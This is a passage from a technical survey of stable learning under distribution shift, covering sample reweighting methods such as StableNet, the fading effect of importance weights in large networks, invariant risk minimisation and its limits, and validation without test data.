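StableNet outperformed the plain network in every row without using any environment labels. The 5:1:1 results on PACS and VLCS are averages over three runs, and the published tables do not include the spread between runs.

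The theory suggests that the gain should grow as the training mixture becomes more uneven, because the background then correlates more strongly with the object. On MNIST-M, the gain rose from 0.4 percentage points with random backgrounds to 9.4 with the dominant one. On PACS, the gain over ResNet-18 was 4.8 points with similar shares, 4.9 at 2:1:1, 4.4 at 3:1:1 and 6.7 at 5:1:1. On VLCS, it was 5.2, 3.8, 3.4 and 6.5 in the same four settings. Zhang and colleagues explain the gains at similar shares by correlations that remain even in an even mixture. Alternatively, changing the sample weights throughout training may help in some general way, as random noise often does. A run with random weights of the same spread would help separate the two explanations.

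Ablation tests on NICO support StableNet's design. Accuracy fell when the algorithm removed only linear correlation, and it rose with the number of Fourier features. Storing features from earlier batches raised accuracy slightly and made the results much less variable. Zhang and colleagues left out CNBB, an earlier balancing method that came with NICO, because they could not get it to work with ResNet-18. The results therefore don't show whether StableNet improves on older ways of balancing learned features.

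By 2022, researchers had applied the decorrelation of learned features to graph networks. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) describes that work and applies the same idea to recommendation.

### What independence means for learned features

In a table of patient records, tumour stage and income have fixed meanings, so making them independent is a definite goal. A network's learned features have no fixed meaning, because any invertible linear transformation of them gives the same predictions once the classifier's coefficients are adjusted to match. Such a transformation generally changes the dependence between the features, and therefore the sample weights that remove it.

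A learned feature can also mix stable and unstable content. Let $S$ and $V$ be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.4, and suppose a network has learned the features

$$Z_1=\frac{S+V}{\sqrt2},\qquad Z_2=\frac{S-V}{\sqrt2}.$$

The covariance of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ is half the difference between the variances of $S$ and $V$, which is zero. Since the two features are jointly normal, they are also independent. StableNet would therefore leave all the weights equal, and $S$ and $V$ would stay correlated. If the outcome is $S$ plus noise, and the regression adds 0.5 times the sum of squared coefficients to the mean squared error, the resulting coefficients are 0.64 on $S$ and 0.10 on $V$. Weights that made $S$ and $V$ themselves independent would reduce the coefficient on $V$ to zero.

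Independence between learned features protects a predictor only if each feature is mainly stable or mainly unstable. The loss does not ensure this. The usual methods for separating the content of features constrain the network directly. Zhang and colleagues reject these methods, arguing that sample weights leave the meaning of the features intact, and report that they could not train a model constrained this way to beat ResNet-18. But the weights also change the loss that trains the network, so they change the features in the next round. The paper's best evidence about the content of the features is a set of maps showing which pixels influence a prediction. In the examples, ResNet-18 responds to both a dog and the water around it, while StableNet responds mostly to the dog.

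Another weakness of DGBR is that the balancing loss also trains the encoder, which can lower the loss without any change in the sample weights. If the encoder made all differences between codes ten times smaller and the coefficients grew tenfold, the predictions would stay the same but the balancing loss would fall by 99 per cent. The penalties on the coefficients and on reconstruction errors discourage this. StableNet avoids the problem by training the network only on the weighted classification loss.

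Successful training can also remove the overlap that balancing needs. In the extreme case, a network trained to tell dogs from cats gives every dog one feature vector and every cat another. Any two features that differ between the classes are then perfectly correlated, and no reweighting that keeps both classes in the sample can change that. Real networks don't usually go this far, but the more closely their features follow the label, the less reweighting can reduce the dependence between those features.

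### When the network fits every training sample

Even good weights may have no lasting effect in a large network. The theory of reweighting concerns models that cannot fit all the data, where the weights affect which samples the model gets wrong. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, pointed out that modern networks can classify every training sample correctly, so there are no training errors for the weights to shift between samples.

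They started from a result about linear classifiers. If a line can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, approaches the line with the widest margin between them. That line depends on where the samples lie, not on how they are weighted.

A case with two samples shows why. Put a positive sample with weight 256 at $x=1$ and a negative one with weight 1 at $x=-1$, and let the classifier's score be $ax+b$. When both samples are far from the boundary, the weighted loss is approximately

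$$256\,e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-(a-b)}.$$

For a given slope $a$, this is smallest at $b=\tfrac12\log256\approx2.77$, which puts the boundary at $x=-2.77/a$. The boundary lies at $-0.28$ when $a=10$ and at $-0.028$ when $a=100$. A steeper slope always lowers the loss, so $a$ keeps growing and the boundary approaches zero, where it would be without weights. But the slope grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps, so the theory doesn't determine how much of the weights' effect remains when training stops.

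Byrd and Lipton measured this on photographs of cats and dogs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 5,000 training images per class and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share had no clear relation to the weights. Networks with different weights agreed on the label of a test image 82 per cent of the time, and networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed 78 per cent of the time. The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which tends to raise agreement, but it still suggests that the weights affected the labels little more than the random starting values did.

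Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. The influence of the weights again disappeared as training went on.

These experiments used fixed weights for whole classes, while DGBR and StableNet give each sample its own weight and keep changing it. That does not by itself avoid the problem. When a linear model with more coefficients than samples is trained by gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, every step adds multiples of the training samples' feature vectors to the coefficients. Only one combination of these vectors fits all the samples exactly, so if training reaches a perfect fit, it ends at the same coefficients under any positive weights, even weights that change at every step. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends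 the theory of fading weights to cases where the algorithm learns the weights together with the model.

The fading effect of weights is a problem for stable prediction because a network can label every training photograph correctly and still rely on grass. It would be harmless in a correct model, which needs no weights because it already ignores the unstable features. Removing samples, unlike weighting them, has a lasting effect because the widest margin depends on which samples are present. Balanced subsampling may therefore suit large networks better than weighting, although it discards data.

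### Early stopping, regularisation and other losses

The simplest solution is to stop training while the weights still have an effect. To show what the weights do in that period, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 samples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the large classes apart by step 40 and separate large from small classes by step 150, but it could not tell the small classes apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had learned all these distinctions about equally well by step 70.

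Their mathematical model treats the features of each training sample as free parameters, on the assumption that a large network can produce almost any features it needs. In this model, the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the table of labels. If the large classes have $R$ times as many samples as the small ones, the network takes $\sqrt R$ times as long to tell the small classes apart as to tell the large ones apart, or about 3.2 times for $R=10$. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the two times equal. Training ends at the same predictions on the training samples with or without weights, so the weights change only the order of learning.

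In stable prediction, balancing weights might similarly help a network learn from images of dogs in the snow as early as from images of dogs on grass. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments varied class sizes, not backgrounds. Early stopping also requires choosing when to stop, and under agnostic selection bias there are no test data to guide that choice.

Regularisation can make the effect of the weights permanent. In the example with two samples, an L2 penalty, which penalises squared coefficients, stops the slope from growing. If it holds $a$ at 10, the boundary stays at $-0.28$. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty and batch normalisation (which rescales the features within each batch) restored part of the effect, but dropout (which switches off random units during training) did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025),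 a small project on CIFAR-10, also found that the weights affected predictions early in training, and that they had a clear impact when combined with an L2 penalty but not with dropout. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights count. An analyst with the right weights would still have to find the penalty that gives them the right influence.

The fading effect of sample weights is consistent with the results of both StableNet and DGBR. Zhang and colleagues trained StableNet for only 30 or 60 passes through the data and used a small L2 penalty, so the sample weights could still have been affecting the model when training stopped. DGBR also penalises the size of its coefficients and matrices. But the fading suggests that StableNet's advantage might shrink with longer training. Its published tests vary the Fourier features and the stored batches,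 not the training time.

Changing the loss is a more direct remedy. The effect fades because cross-entropy falls exponentially as a sample moves away from the boundary, so even a weight of 256 amounts to a fixed shift of 5.5 in the score. Suppose the loss instead falls as one over the distance from the boundary, measured by the score. In the same example, the weighted loss is

$$\frac{256}{a+b}+\frac{1}{a-b},$$

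which is smallest when $(a+b)/(a-b)=16$. The boundary is then at $x=-15/17\approx-0.88$ for every slope, so the weights keep their full effect however long training lasts. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites work on another altered loss, the vector scaling loss, that also overcomes the problem in models with more parameters than samples. Such losses ensure that the weights count, but they can't make up for weights that balance the wrong features.

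*Thumb on the Scale* studies a setting in which ordinary weights keep their influence. It freezes a trained network and retrains only the last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every sample. This setting would also suit balancing weights, because the features stay fixed, so one set of weights can be used throughout training, and the final step is the kind of regression the theory was developed for. Retraining the last layer would not separate features that mix an animal with its background, though, and balancing several hundred correlated features would still require very uneven weights. The direct evidence on pretrained models is also limited to BERT and a ResNet-18 pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. Both are far smaller than current models, and *Thumb on the Scale* notes earlier findings that larger models respond less to loss weights than smaller ones.

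## How reweighting relates to invariant risk minimisation

The methods described so far use a single training sample to find stable features. A second family of methods, the best known of which is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), compares samples from several environments, such as different hospitals, and keeps the relations that hold in all of them. IRM can discard some features that no weights based on $X$ can remove, but it needs data from more than one environment.

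### Invariant causal prediction

IRM builds on a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that some set of features $S^*$ has the same linear relation to the outcome in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma^*+\epsilon^e.$$

The coefficients $\gamma^*$ are nonzero only for the features in $S^*$. The noise $\epsilon^e$ is independent of those features and has the same distribution in every environment, while the distribution of $X$ may change in any way. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption as long as the differences between environments don't directly affect $Y$.

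The faster of the paper's two versions works as follows.

1. For every subset of the features, fit a linear regression to the pooled data and test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Return the features that all the remaining subsets have in common.

The method returns the features common to all the subsets that pass the test. Whenever $S^*$ passes, these features all belong to $S^*$. So if the test wrongly rejects $S^*$ at most 5 per cent of the time, the method returns only features in $S^*$ with probability at least 95 per cent.

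This guarantee makes the method conservative. With a single environment, the empty set passes, so the method returns no features. It also has to test $2^p$ subsets of $p$ features, which is more than a million when $p = 20$.

An analyst with one sample can split it into artificial environments, but Peters and colleagues allow this only with a variable that the outcome does not influence. For example, patients can be split by year of admission, but splitting them by whether they received hospice care can change the relation between $S^*$ and survival, because approaching death leads to hospice care.

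### The two-level objective and its practical version

Searching through subsets makes little sense for photographs, where no set of pixels is a plausible cause of the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn a representation $\Phi(X)$ instead of selecting features. They look for a representation on which one predictor $h$ is optimal in every training environment at once:

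$$\min_{\Phi,\,h}\;\sum_{e}R^e(h\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\in\arg\min_{\bar h}R^e(\bar h\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Here $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$, and $h\circ\Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first and then $h$. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for a candidate $\Phi$ requires solving a separate minimisation in each environment.

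For squared error and cross-entropy, IRM's constraint means that $\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=z]$ is the same in all environments where the value $z$ occurs. The expected outcome given the original features may still differ between environments. IRM thus looks for learned features under which the differences between environments behave like covariate shift, at least for the expected outcome.

Solving the two-level problem directly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues propose a simpler version called IRMv1. It lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself and replaces $h$ with multiplication by a number $c$, fixed at 1:

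$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial c}R^e(c\,\Phi)\Big|_{c=1}\right)^2\right].$$

If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative of that loss with respect to the scale is not zero, so the penalty is positive. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the balance between training error and invariance.

Arjovsky and colleagues show why comparing the best coefficients in each environment works badly, though it may seem more natural than using the squared derivative. As $\Phi$ shrinks an unstable feature towards zero, the regression on top compensates with an ever larger coefficient, so the measured difference between environments jumps at the point where the feature disappears. The squared derivative changes smoothly, although the objective as a whole can still have several local minima.

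### A feature that results from the outcome

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the problem with a small example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. All the variables are normal, and the best prediction from both features is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1,X_2]=\frac{X_1}{\sigma^2+1}+\frac{\sigma^2X_2}{\sigma^2+1}.$$

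Reweighting can't remove $X_2$ here. The linear model is correct, so with unlimited data any positive weights based on $X$ leave both coefficients unchanged. At $\sigma^2=1$, each coefficient is 0.5, and the mean squared error in training is 0.5, compared with 1 for a prediction from $X_1$ alone. If the noise in $X_2$ has variance 100 at test time, the error of the two-feature predictor rises to $0.25\times1+0.25\times100=25.25$, while that of $X_1$ alone is still 1. With limited data, reweighting would do harm, because the two features have a correlation of 0.58, and weights that make them independent without changing their own distributions would have infinite variance.

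The example violates the stability assumption, because $X_2$ helps predict $Y$ even when $X_1$ is known. The problem becomes visible with a second environment. The table shows the regression coefficients when $\sigma^2$ is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.

| Features in the regression | $\sigma^2=1$ | $\sigma^2=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.80 |

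Only the regression on $X_1$ is the same in both. IRMv1 finds it without trying the subsets one by one. For a linear predictor $\Phi=aX_1+bX_2$ and squared error, half the derivative in the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\Phi-Y)\Phi]=\sigma^2\bigl[(a+b)(a+b-1)+b(b-1)\bigr]+b^2.$$

This can be zero at two different values of $\sigma^2$ only if the bracket and $b^2$ are both zero, which means $b=0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. The error is $\sigma^2$ when $a=1$ and $2\sigma^2$ when $a=0$. With a large enough $\lambda$, IRMv1 therefore comes arbitrarily close to predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone. Invariant causal prediction would reject even the regression on $X_1$, because the variance of its residuals changes from 1 to 4.

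A second environment helps only if the regression coefficients differ between environments. If only the variance of $X_1$ changed, the coefficients on both features would stay at 0.50, and IRM would keep $X_2$. The size of the difference also matters. With 100 samples from each environment in the table, the two coefficients on $X_2$ in the joint regression differ by about 4.7 standard errors. Arjovsky and colleagues use $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, for which these coefficients are 0.91 and 0.95, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors with 100 samples each.

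IRM can also handle the selection rule that favours $V=Y$, where weights based on $X$ fail. Two samples with different strengths of selection would have different relations between $V$ and $Y$ but the same relation between $S$ and $Y$.

Arjovsky and colleagues test IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. They label each image by whether its digit is below 5, then flip a quarter of the labels. The colour agrees with the resulting label in 80 per cent of images in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 87.4 per cent in training and 17.1 per cent in the test. IRMv1 reached 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the test, where a network given images without colour reached a similar 73.0 per cent. The comparison favours IRMv1 because, as Kamath, Tangella and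 colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings partly by accuracy in the test environment and set those for ordinary training arbitrarily.

### One environment and a misspecified model

With only one training environment, IRM is the same as ordinary training. The predictor with the lowest loss in that environment is optimal there by definition, so it satisfies IRM's constraint.

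Reweighting can still help in this case if the model is misspecified. In the earlier example with $Y=S_1+S_2+S_1S_2$, where a linear regression omits the interaction, IRM gives $V$ the same misleading coefficient as least squares, 0.6, while independence weights reduce it to zero.

A second environment would let IRM reach the same predictor. Let $r$ be the correlation between $V$ and $S_1S_2$, which is 0.6 in the first environment, and suppose it is 0.2 in the second. For $\Phi=a_1S_1+a_2S_2+bV$,

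$$\mathbb{E}[(\Phi-Y)\Phi]=a_1(a_1-1)+a_2(a_2-1)+b(b-r).$$

This expression can be zero in both environments only if $b=0$. Among the remaining solutions, $a_1=a_2=1$ has the lowest error. Invariant risk minimisation, which compares two samples, therefore arrives at the same predictor as reweighting a single sample.

If the model included the interaction, neither method would be necessary, because the full set of features would already satisfy IRM's constraint.

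A model that is too simple can also leave IRM with no useful predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example $Y=X^2$, where $X$ is normal with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments. The best linear fit in each environment has slope zero and a constant equal to the variance of $X$. The only invariant linear rule always predicts zero, although $X$ fully determines $Y$. They suggest lowering the penalty in such cases and returning to ordinary training.

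### What each approach requires

| | Reweighting | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One sample, without environment labels | Samples from several environments, each with a label for its environment |
| Main assumption | $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ depends only on $S$ and is the same everywhere | For some representation $\Phi$, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi(X)]$ is the same everywhere |
| Shift it can handle | Covariate shift | Also changes in $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$, if the training environments reveal them |
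| What it estimates | Sample weights, then a predictor on the weighted data | A representation and a predictor together |
| When it has no effect | The model is correct and data are plentiful | There is one environment, or the environments don't differ in a relevant way |

In 2018, before IRM appeared, Kuang and colleagues objected that methods comparing environments depend on diverse training data, can't deal with shifts absent from those data, and may take time that grows exponentially with the number of features. IRM avoids the exponential search by training with gradients. The case where only the variance of $X_1$ changes shows that the other two objections still apply to IRM.

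In *Stable learning establishes some common ground between causal inference and machine learning*, Cui and Athey (2022) defend the wider programme. They argue that ideas from causal inference, which is usually valued for predicting the effects of interventions, can also improve ordinary prediction when stability, explainability or fairness matters. They present stable learning as a bridge between the precise models of causal inference and the black-box models of machine learning.

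IRM also gives this argument some support. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor that is invariant under every intervention that leaves the mechanism for $Y$ intact uses only the direct causes of $Y$. In practice, both approaches fall short of this ideal. In the earlier example of stained fingers and lung disease, weights based on one country's data keep the stains as a predictor. With data from both countries, IRM would reject the stains, because the disease rate among people with stained fingers differs between the countries. It would then have no other feature to use, so it would predict the overall rate of 11 per cent for everyone.

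### How many environments are enough?

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all other environments if the training environments are numerous and different enough. With $d$ features and a representation of rank $r$, the theorem requires more than $d-r+d/r$ training environments, which means at least eight for ten features and a rank of five. The researchers call this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Two were also enough in the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, where the theorem requires at least four.

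Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that IRM can need a large number of training environments. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The invariant features are normal with mean $y\mu_c$, and the environmental features are normal with mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ changes from one environment to the next. The learner sees a mixture of these features and has unlimited data from each environment. If the mixture and the representation are linear, IRM discards all $d_e$ environmental features when there are more than $d_e$ training environments, apart from exceptional cases. With $d_e$ or fewer environments and linearly independent means $\mu_e$, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training loss than the correct predictor, so IRM selects it instead.

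In an invented example with one invariant feature and two environmental features, all variances are 1 and the classes are balanced. The invariant feature has mean $y$. The environmental features have means $(2y, y)$ in the first training environment and $(y, 2y)$ in the second. Their sum, divided by $\sqrt2$, has mean $2.12y$ in both environments, so it looks invariant. A classifier that uses this sum and the invariant feature misclassifies 1 per cent of training cases, compared with 16 per cent for the invariant feature alone. In a new environment with means $(-y, -2y)$, it misclassifies 93 per cent of cases. A third training environment with means $(2y, 0)$ would have shown that the sum is not invariant.

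Whether real problems require so many environments depends on how the environments vary. Kamath and colleagues prove a more favourable result for features and outcomes with finitely many possible values. If the probabilities change smoothly enough with some underlying parameter to be analytic functions of it, almost any two environments identify every predictor that is invariant across all of them. Continuity alone is not enough, because the probabilities may start to change in a new way outside the training range. The result also applies only to IRM's original objective with an unrestricted $h$, which is hard to compute.

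### Memorising the training environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues' second objection concerns non-linear representations. They construct a predictor that behaves like the correct one near the training environments and like one produced by ordinary training everywhere else. Few training samples fall outside the first region, so the IRM penalty is tiny.

With 100 environmental features of variance 1, one version of this predictor differs from the correct one on fewer than 4 in a million training samples. A typical sample is about 10 units from its own mean. If a test environment's mean is at least 34 units from both training means and from their negatives, the theorem's bound implies that the predictor agrees with one trained the ordinary way on at least 98 per cent of the test data. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the predictor is wrong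 on almost all of the test data.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Reweighting has a similar limitation, since it cannot create combinations of features that are missing from the sample.

### When IRMv1 accepts the wrong predictor

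Kamath and colleagues object mainly to IRMv1's use of a scalar multiplier as a shortcut. The multiplier checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help, so a predictor can pass without being invariant.

They reduce Colored MNIST to two features with values $+1$ and $-1$. $X_1$ stands for the digit and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. $X_2$ stands for the colour and differs from $Y$ with a probability $\beta$ that varies. Let a predictor give the value $u$ when both features are $+1$ and $v$ when $X_1=1$ and $X_2=-1$, with the opposite values when both signs flip. For squared error, the derivative in the penalty can be zero at every $\beta$ only if

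$$u=v\qquad\text{or}\qquad u+v=\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}.$$

The first condition gives the predictor that ignores colour, with $u=v=1-2\alpha$, and the one that always predicts zero. The second gives two more predictors, which use colour. These exist only if $8\alpha^2-8\alpha+1\ge0$, which means $\alpha$ is at most 0.1464 or at least 0.8536.

The table shows the results for $\alpha=0.1$ with training environments at $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.25$. The loss is half the squared error. The scalar constraint row shows the limit of IRMv1 for very large $\lambda$.

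| Method | $u$ | $v$ | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| IRM with unrestricted $h$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the scalar constraint | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The scalar constraint makes the predictor rely more on colour than ordinary training does. Adding any number of training environments with $\beta$ below 0.28 would not change this.

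The extra solutions do limited damage in some respects. They don't exist in the original Colored MNIST, where $\alpha=0.25$. All three predictors in the table agree on the class of every input and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks in the problematic setting, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. It failed more clearly with a network that processed the digit and the colour separately.

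Sampling noise can also make IRM fail. With three training environments at $\alpha=0.25$, exact IRM finds the correct predictor. Kamath and colleagues then changed the probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate finite samples. No useful predictor was exactly invariant any more, and only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the scalar constraint. IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such noise, but above some value of $\lambda$ it also collapses to the zero predictor.

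Even exact invariance doesn't guarantee the lowest worst-case error. In another of their examples, two features each have an invariant relation to the outcome, but no invariant predictor can use both. IRM chooses the feature with the lower training loss, which can have the higher loss in other environments (up to 0.50, compared with 0.47 for the other feature).

### Inferring environments from pooled data

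Many datasets have no environment labels. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu et al., 2021) tries to recover them from the pooled sample by alternating between two steps, each of which helps improve the other. The first step groups the samples into environments according to how the features currently classed as unstable relate to the outcome. The second uses these environments to update which features are classed as having an invariant relation to the outcome.

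The method needs hidden differences within the sample. Without them, the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$ has two possible causal explanations. At $\sigma^2=1$, the same joint distribution arises if $X_2$ has variance 3, $Y$ is $\tfrac23X_2$ plus noise of variance $\tfrac23$, and $X_1$ is $\tfrac12Y$ plus noise of variance $\tfrac12$. In this second model, $X_2$ is the cause and $X_1$ is the effect, so no algorithm can determine from this distribution alone which feature to keep.

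Using the outcome to form the environments also carries the risk that Peters and colleagues warned about. In the four-cell example of global balancing, $S$ and $V$ agree in 80 per cent of the units, and 90 per cent of the units with $S=1$ have $Y=1$. If an algorithm puts the units with $V=Y$ in one group and the rest in another, the relation between $V$ and $Y$ is reversed between the groups, which exposes $V$ as unstable. But among units with $S=1$, the share with $Y=1$ also differs, at 97 per cent in the first group and 69 per cent in the second, so IRM would reject the stable feature $S$ as well.

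Auxiliary variables can make it safer to group samples into environments. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, use them to infer environments when environment labels are missing. As in invariant causal prediction, the outcome should not influence the variables used to define environments.

### Learning weights for invariance

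The random sample weighting of He and colleagues, described earlier, creates artificial environments by reweighting one sample. Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, instead use an invariance criterion to choose the weights, aiming to prevent IRM from overfitting in large networks. If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, the derivatives in the IRMv1 penalty are close to zero in every environment, whichever features the network uses.

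The reweighting method has two levels. The inner level trains the network in the ordinary way on weighted samples. The outer level adjusts the weights so that the trained network does well on a criterion such as the IRM penalty, measured on held-out data. The outer level therefore searches over sample weights instead of all the network's parameters.

Because these weights can depend on the outcome, they could in principle undo the selection rule that favours $V=Y$. Several environments would provide the information that a single sample lacks. But the variance problem remains. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, one could remove $X_2$ by making it independent of $Y$ at each value of $X_1$. Given $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ have a correlation of 0.71, so the ideal weights would again have infinite variance.

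Wang and colleagues combine weighting and invariance in a different way. Their method, ECTR, keeps the environments equally important but gives more weight to difficult samples within each one. These may be the few training images that contradict a misleading background. Let $R^e_W$ be the weighted loss in environment $e$. The network minimises, and an adversary that sets the weights maximises,

$$\text{average of } R^e_W\;+\;\lambda\times\text{average of }\left|\frac{\partial R^e_W}{\partial c}\right|\;-\;\beta\times\text{unevenness of the weights},$$

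where $c$ is the same scalar multiplier as in IRMv1. The unevenness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from equal weights within each environment, and $\beta$ here is a penalty strength. The same weights enter both the loss and the invariance penalty, which Wang and colleagues consider the main advance.

In the hardest simulation, a misleading feature agreed with the label 99.9 and 90 per cent of the time in the two training environments, but only 20 and 0.1 per cent of the time in the test environments. The noise in the features also increased. Averaged over three runs, ECTR's worst-group accuracy was 68.4 per cent, against 60.5 per cent for a version that applied the invariance penalty to the unweighted loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing the weights, because the second version also learned much less even weights. Its effective sample size was 8 per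 cent of the full sample, compared with 70 per cent for ECTR, and the higher variance may explain some of its lower accuracy.

The adversary gives more weight to samples that are hard to fit, whereas the joint optimisation in CRLR gives them less. If the losses are fixed and $\lambda=0$, ECTR's ideal weights are proportional to $\exp(\text{loss}/\beta)$. Suppose that 90 per cent of the samples with a given value of $S$ have $Y=1$, and the model correctly predicts a probability of 0.9. With $\beta=1$, each sample with $Y=0$ gets nine times the weight of a sample with $Y=1$, so the weighted share with $Y=1$ falls to 50 per cent. With $\beta=10$, it falls only to 88 per cent. ECTR therefore needs a strong penalty on uneven weights to preserve the stable relation between $S$ and $Y$.

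### When the prediction rule varies

Both reweighting and IRM assume that some relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, LADDER, learns one representation of an image's content and another of its style, such as the type of habitat in wildlife photographs. It then trains a separate classifier on the content for each source environment.

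At test time, LADDER compares the new environment's style distribution with those of the source environments and selects the closest ones. It weights their classifiers in proportion to $\exp(-d_e/\tau)$, where $d_e$ is the distance to source environment $e$ and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. With distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and $\tau=0.5$, the three classifiers get weights of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. The weights apply to whole classifiers, so LADDER does not balance features or change the importance of individual training samples.

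LADDER requires unlabelled data from the test environment, which are unavailable under agnostic selection bias. Instead of invariance, it assumes that environments with similar styles have similar prediction rules. This assumption can fail if two hospitals use the same scanner but treat different kinds of patients. Even when it holds, the source environments have to cover the range of possible styles. One term in the bound on LADDER's parameter error is proportional to $(K/E)^{1/m}$, where $K$ is the number of classifiers it combines, $E$ is the number of source environments and $m$ is the number of dimensions in which styles vary. With five dimensions and a fixed $K$, halving this term requires 32 times as many source environments.

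## Tuning without test data, and results on real data

Reweighting methods have penalties whose strengths the analyst has to choose. Deep Global Balancing Regression (DGBR) has seven, and Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR) has four. The analyst usually holds back a random part of the data, fits the model to the rest with different strengths, and keeps the version with the lowest error on the held-back part. In stable prediction this tends to pick the wrong version, because the held-back part contains the same misleading correlations as the rest of the sample.

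In the earlier example with $Y=S_1+S_2+S_1S_2$, the linear regression has a mean squared error of 0.64 with the unstable feature $V$ and 1 without it, on data like the training sample. A random validation split therefore favours using $V$, even though using $V$ more than doubles the error when $V$ agrees with $S_1S_2$ in only 20 per cent of cases.

### Validation sets made from the training sample

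A useful validation set must differ from the training sample in the way future data might. In 2018, Kuang and colleagues built such sets from the training sample.

1. Fit the model with balancing weights, and classify as noisy the features that have no large estimated effect.
2. Resample the training data non-randomly, so that the distribution of these noisy features changes from one validation set to the next.
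3. For each combination of penalties on a grid, compute the root mean square error on every validation set, and choose the combination with the lowest value of

$$\text{Average error}+5\times\text{Stability error}.$$

They tuned the baselines by the same criterion. The factor of 5 is their choice and doesn't follow from the theory. With this factor, a fall of 0.01 in stability error offsets a rise of 0.05 in average error. In the earlier example with four hospitals, the predictor that failed badly at one hospital scores 1.20, and the steadier one scores 0.26.

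The result depends heavily on how the analyst resamples. If the validation sets in the $S_1S_2$ example differ only in how often $V=1$, the regression with $V$ has a mean squared error of 0.64 in all of them, because $V$ agrees with $S_1S_2$ in 80 per cent of cases whatever its value. It would still score better than the regression without $V$. If the agreement instead varies from 80 to 50 to 20 per cent across the sets, its root mean square errors are 0.80, 1.17 and 1.44, which gives a score of 2.75, against 1 for the regression without $V$. Kuang and colleagues do want the joint distribution of the features to change, especially in ways that would mislead a model that fails to control for the stable ones. But an analyst who doesn't know about $S_1S_2$ has no particular reason to vary how often $V$ agrees with it.

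The procedure is also circular, because it uses the method's own estimates to choose which features to vary across the validation sets. If balancing fails to remove the influence of an unstable feature, that feature keeps a large coefficient, so the procedure treats it as stable and does not vary it. For example, in the $S_1S_2$ case, weights that balance only pairs of features leave the coefficients at 1, 1 and 0.6. None of these is small, so the procedure has no noisy feature to vary and does not detect the failure.

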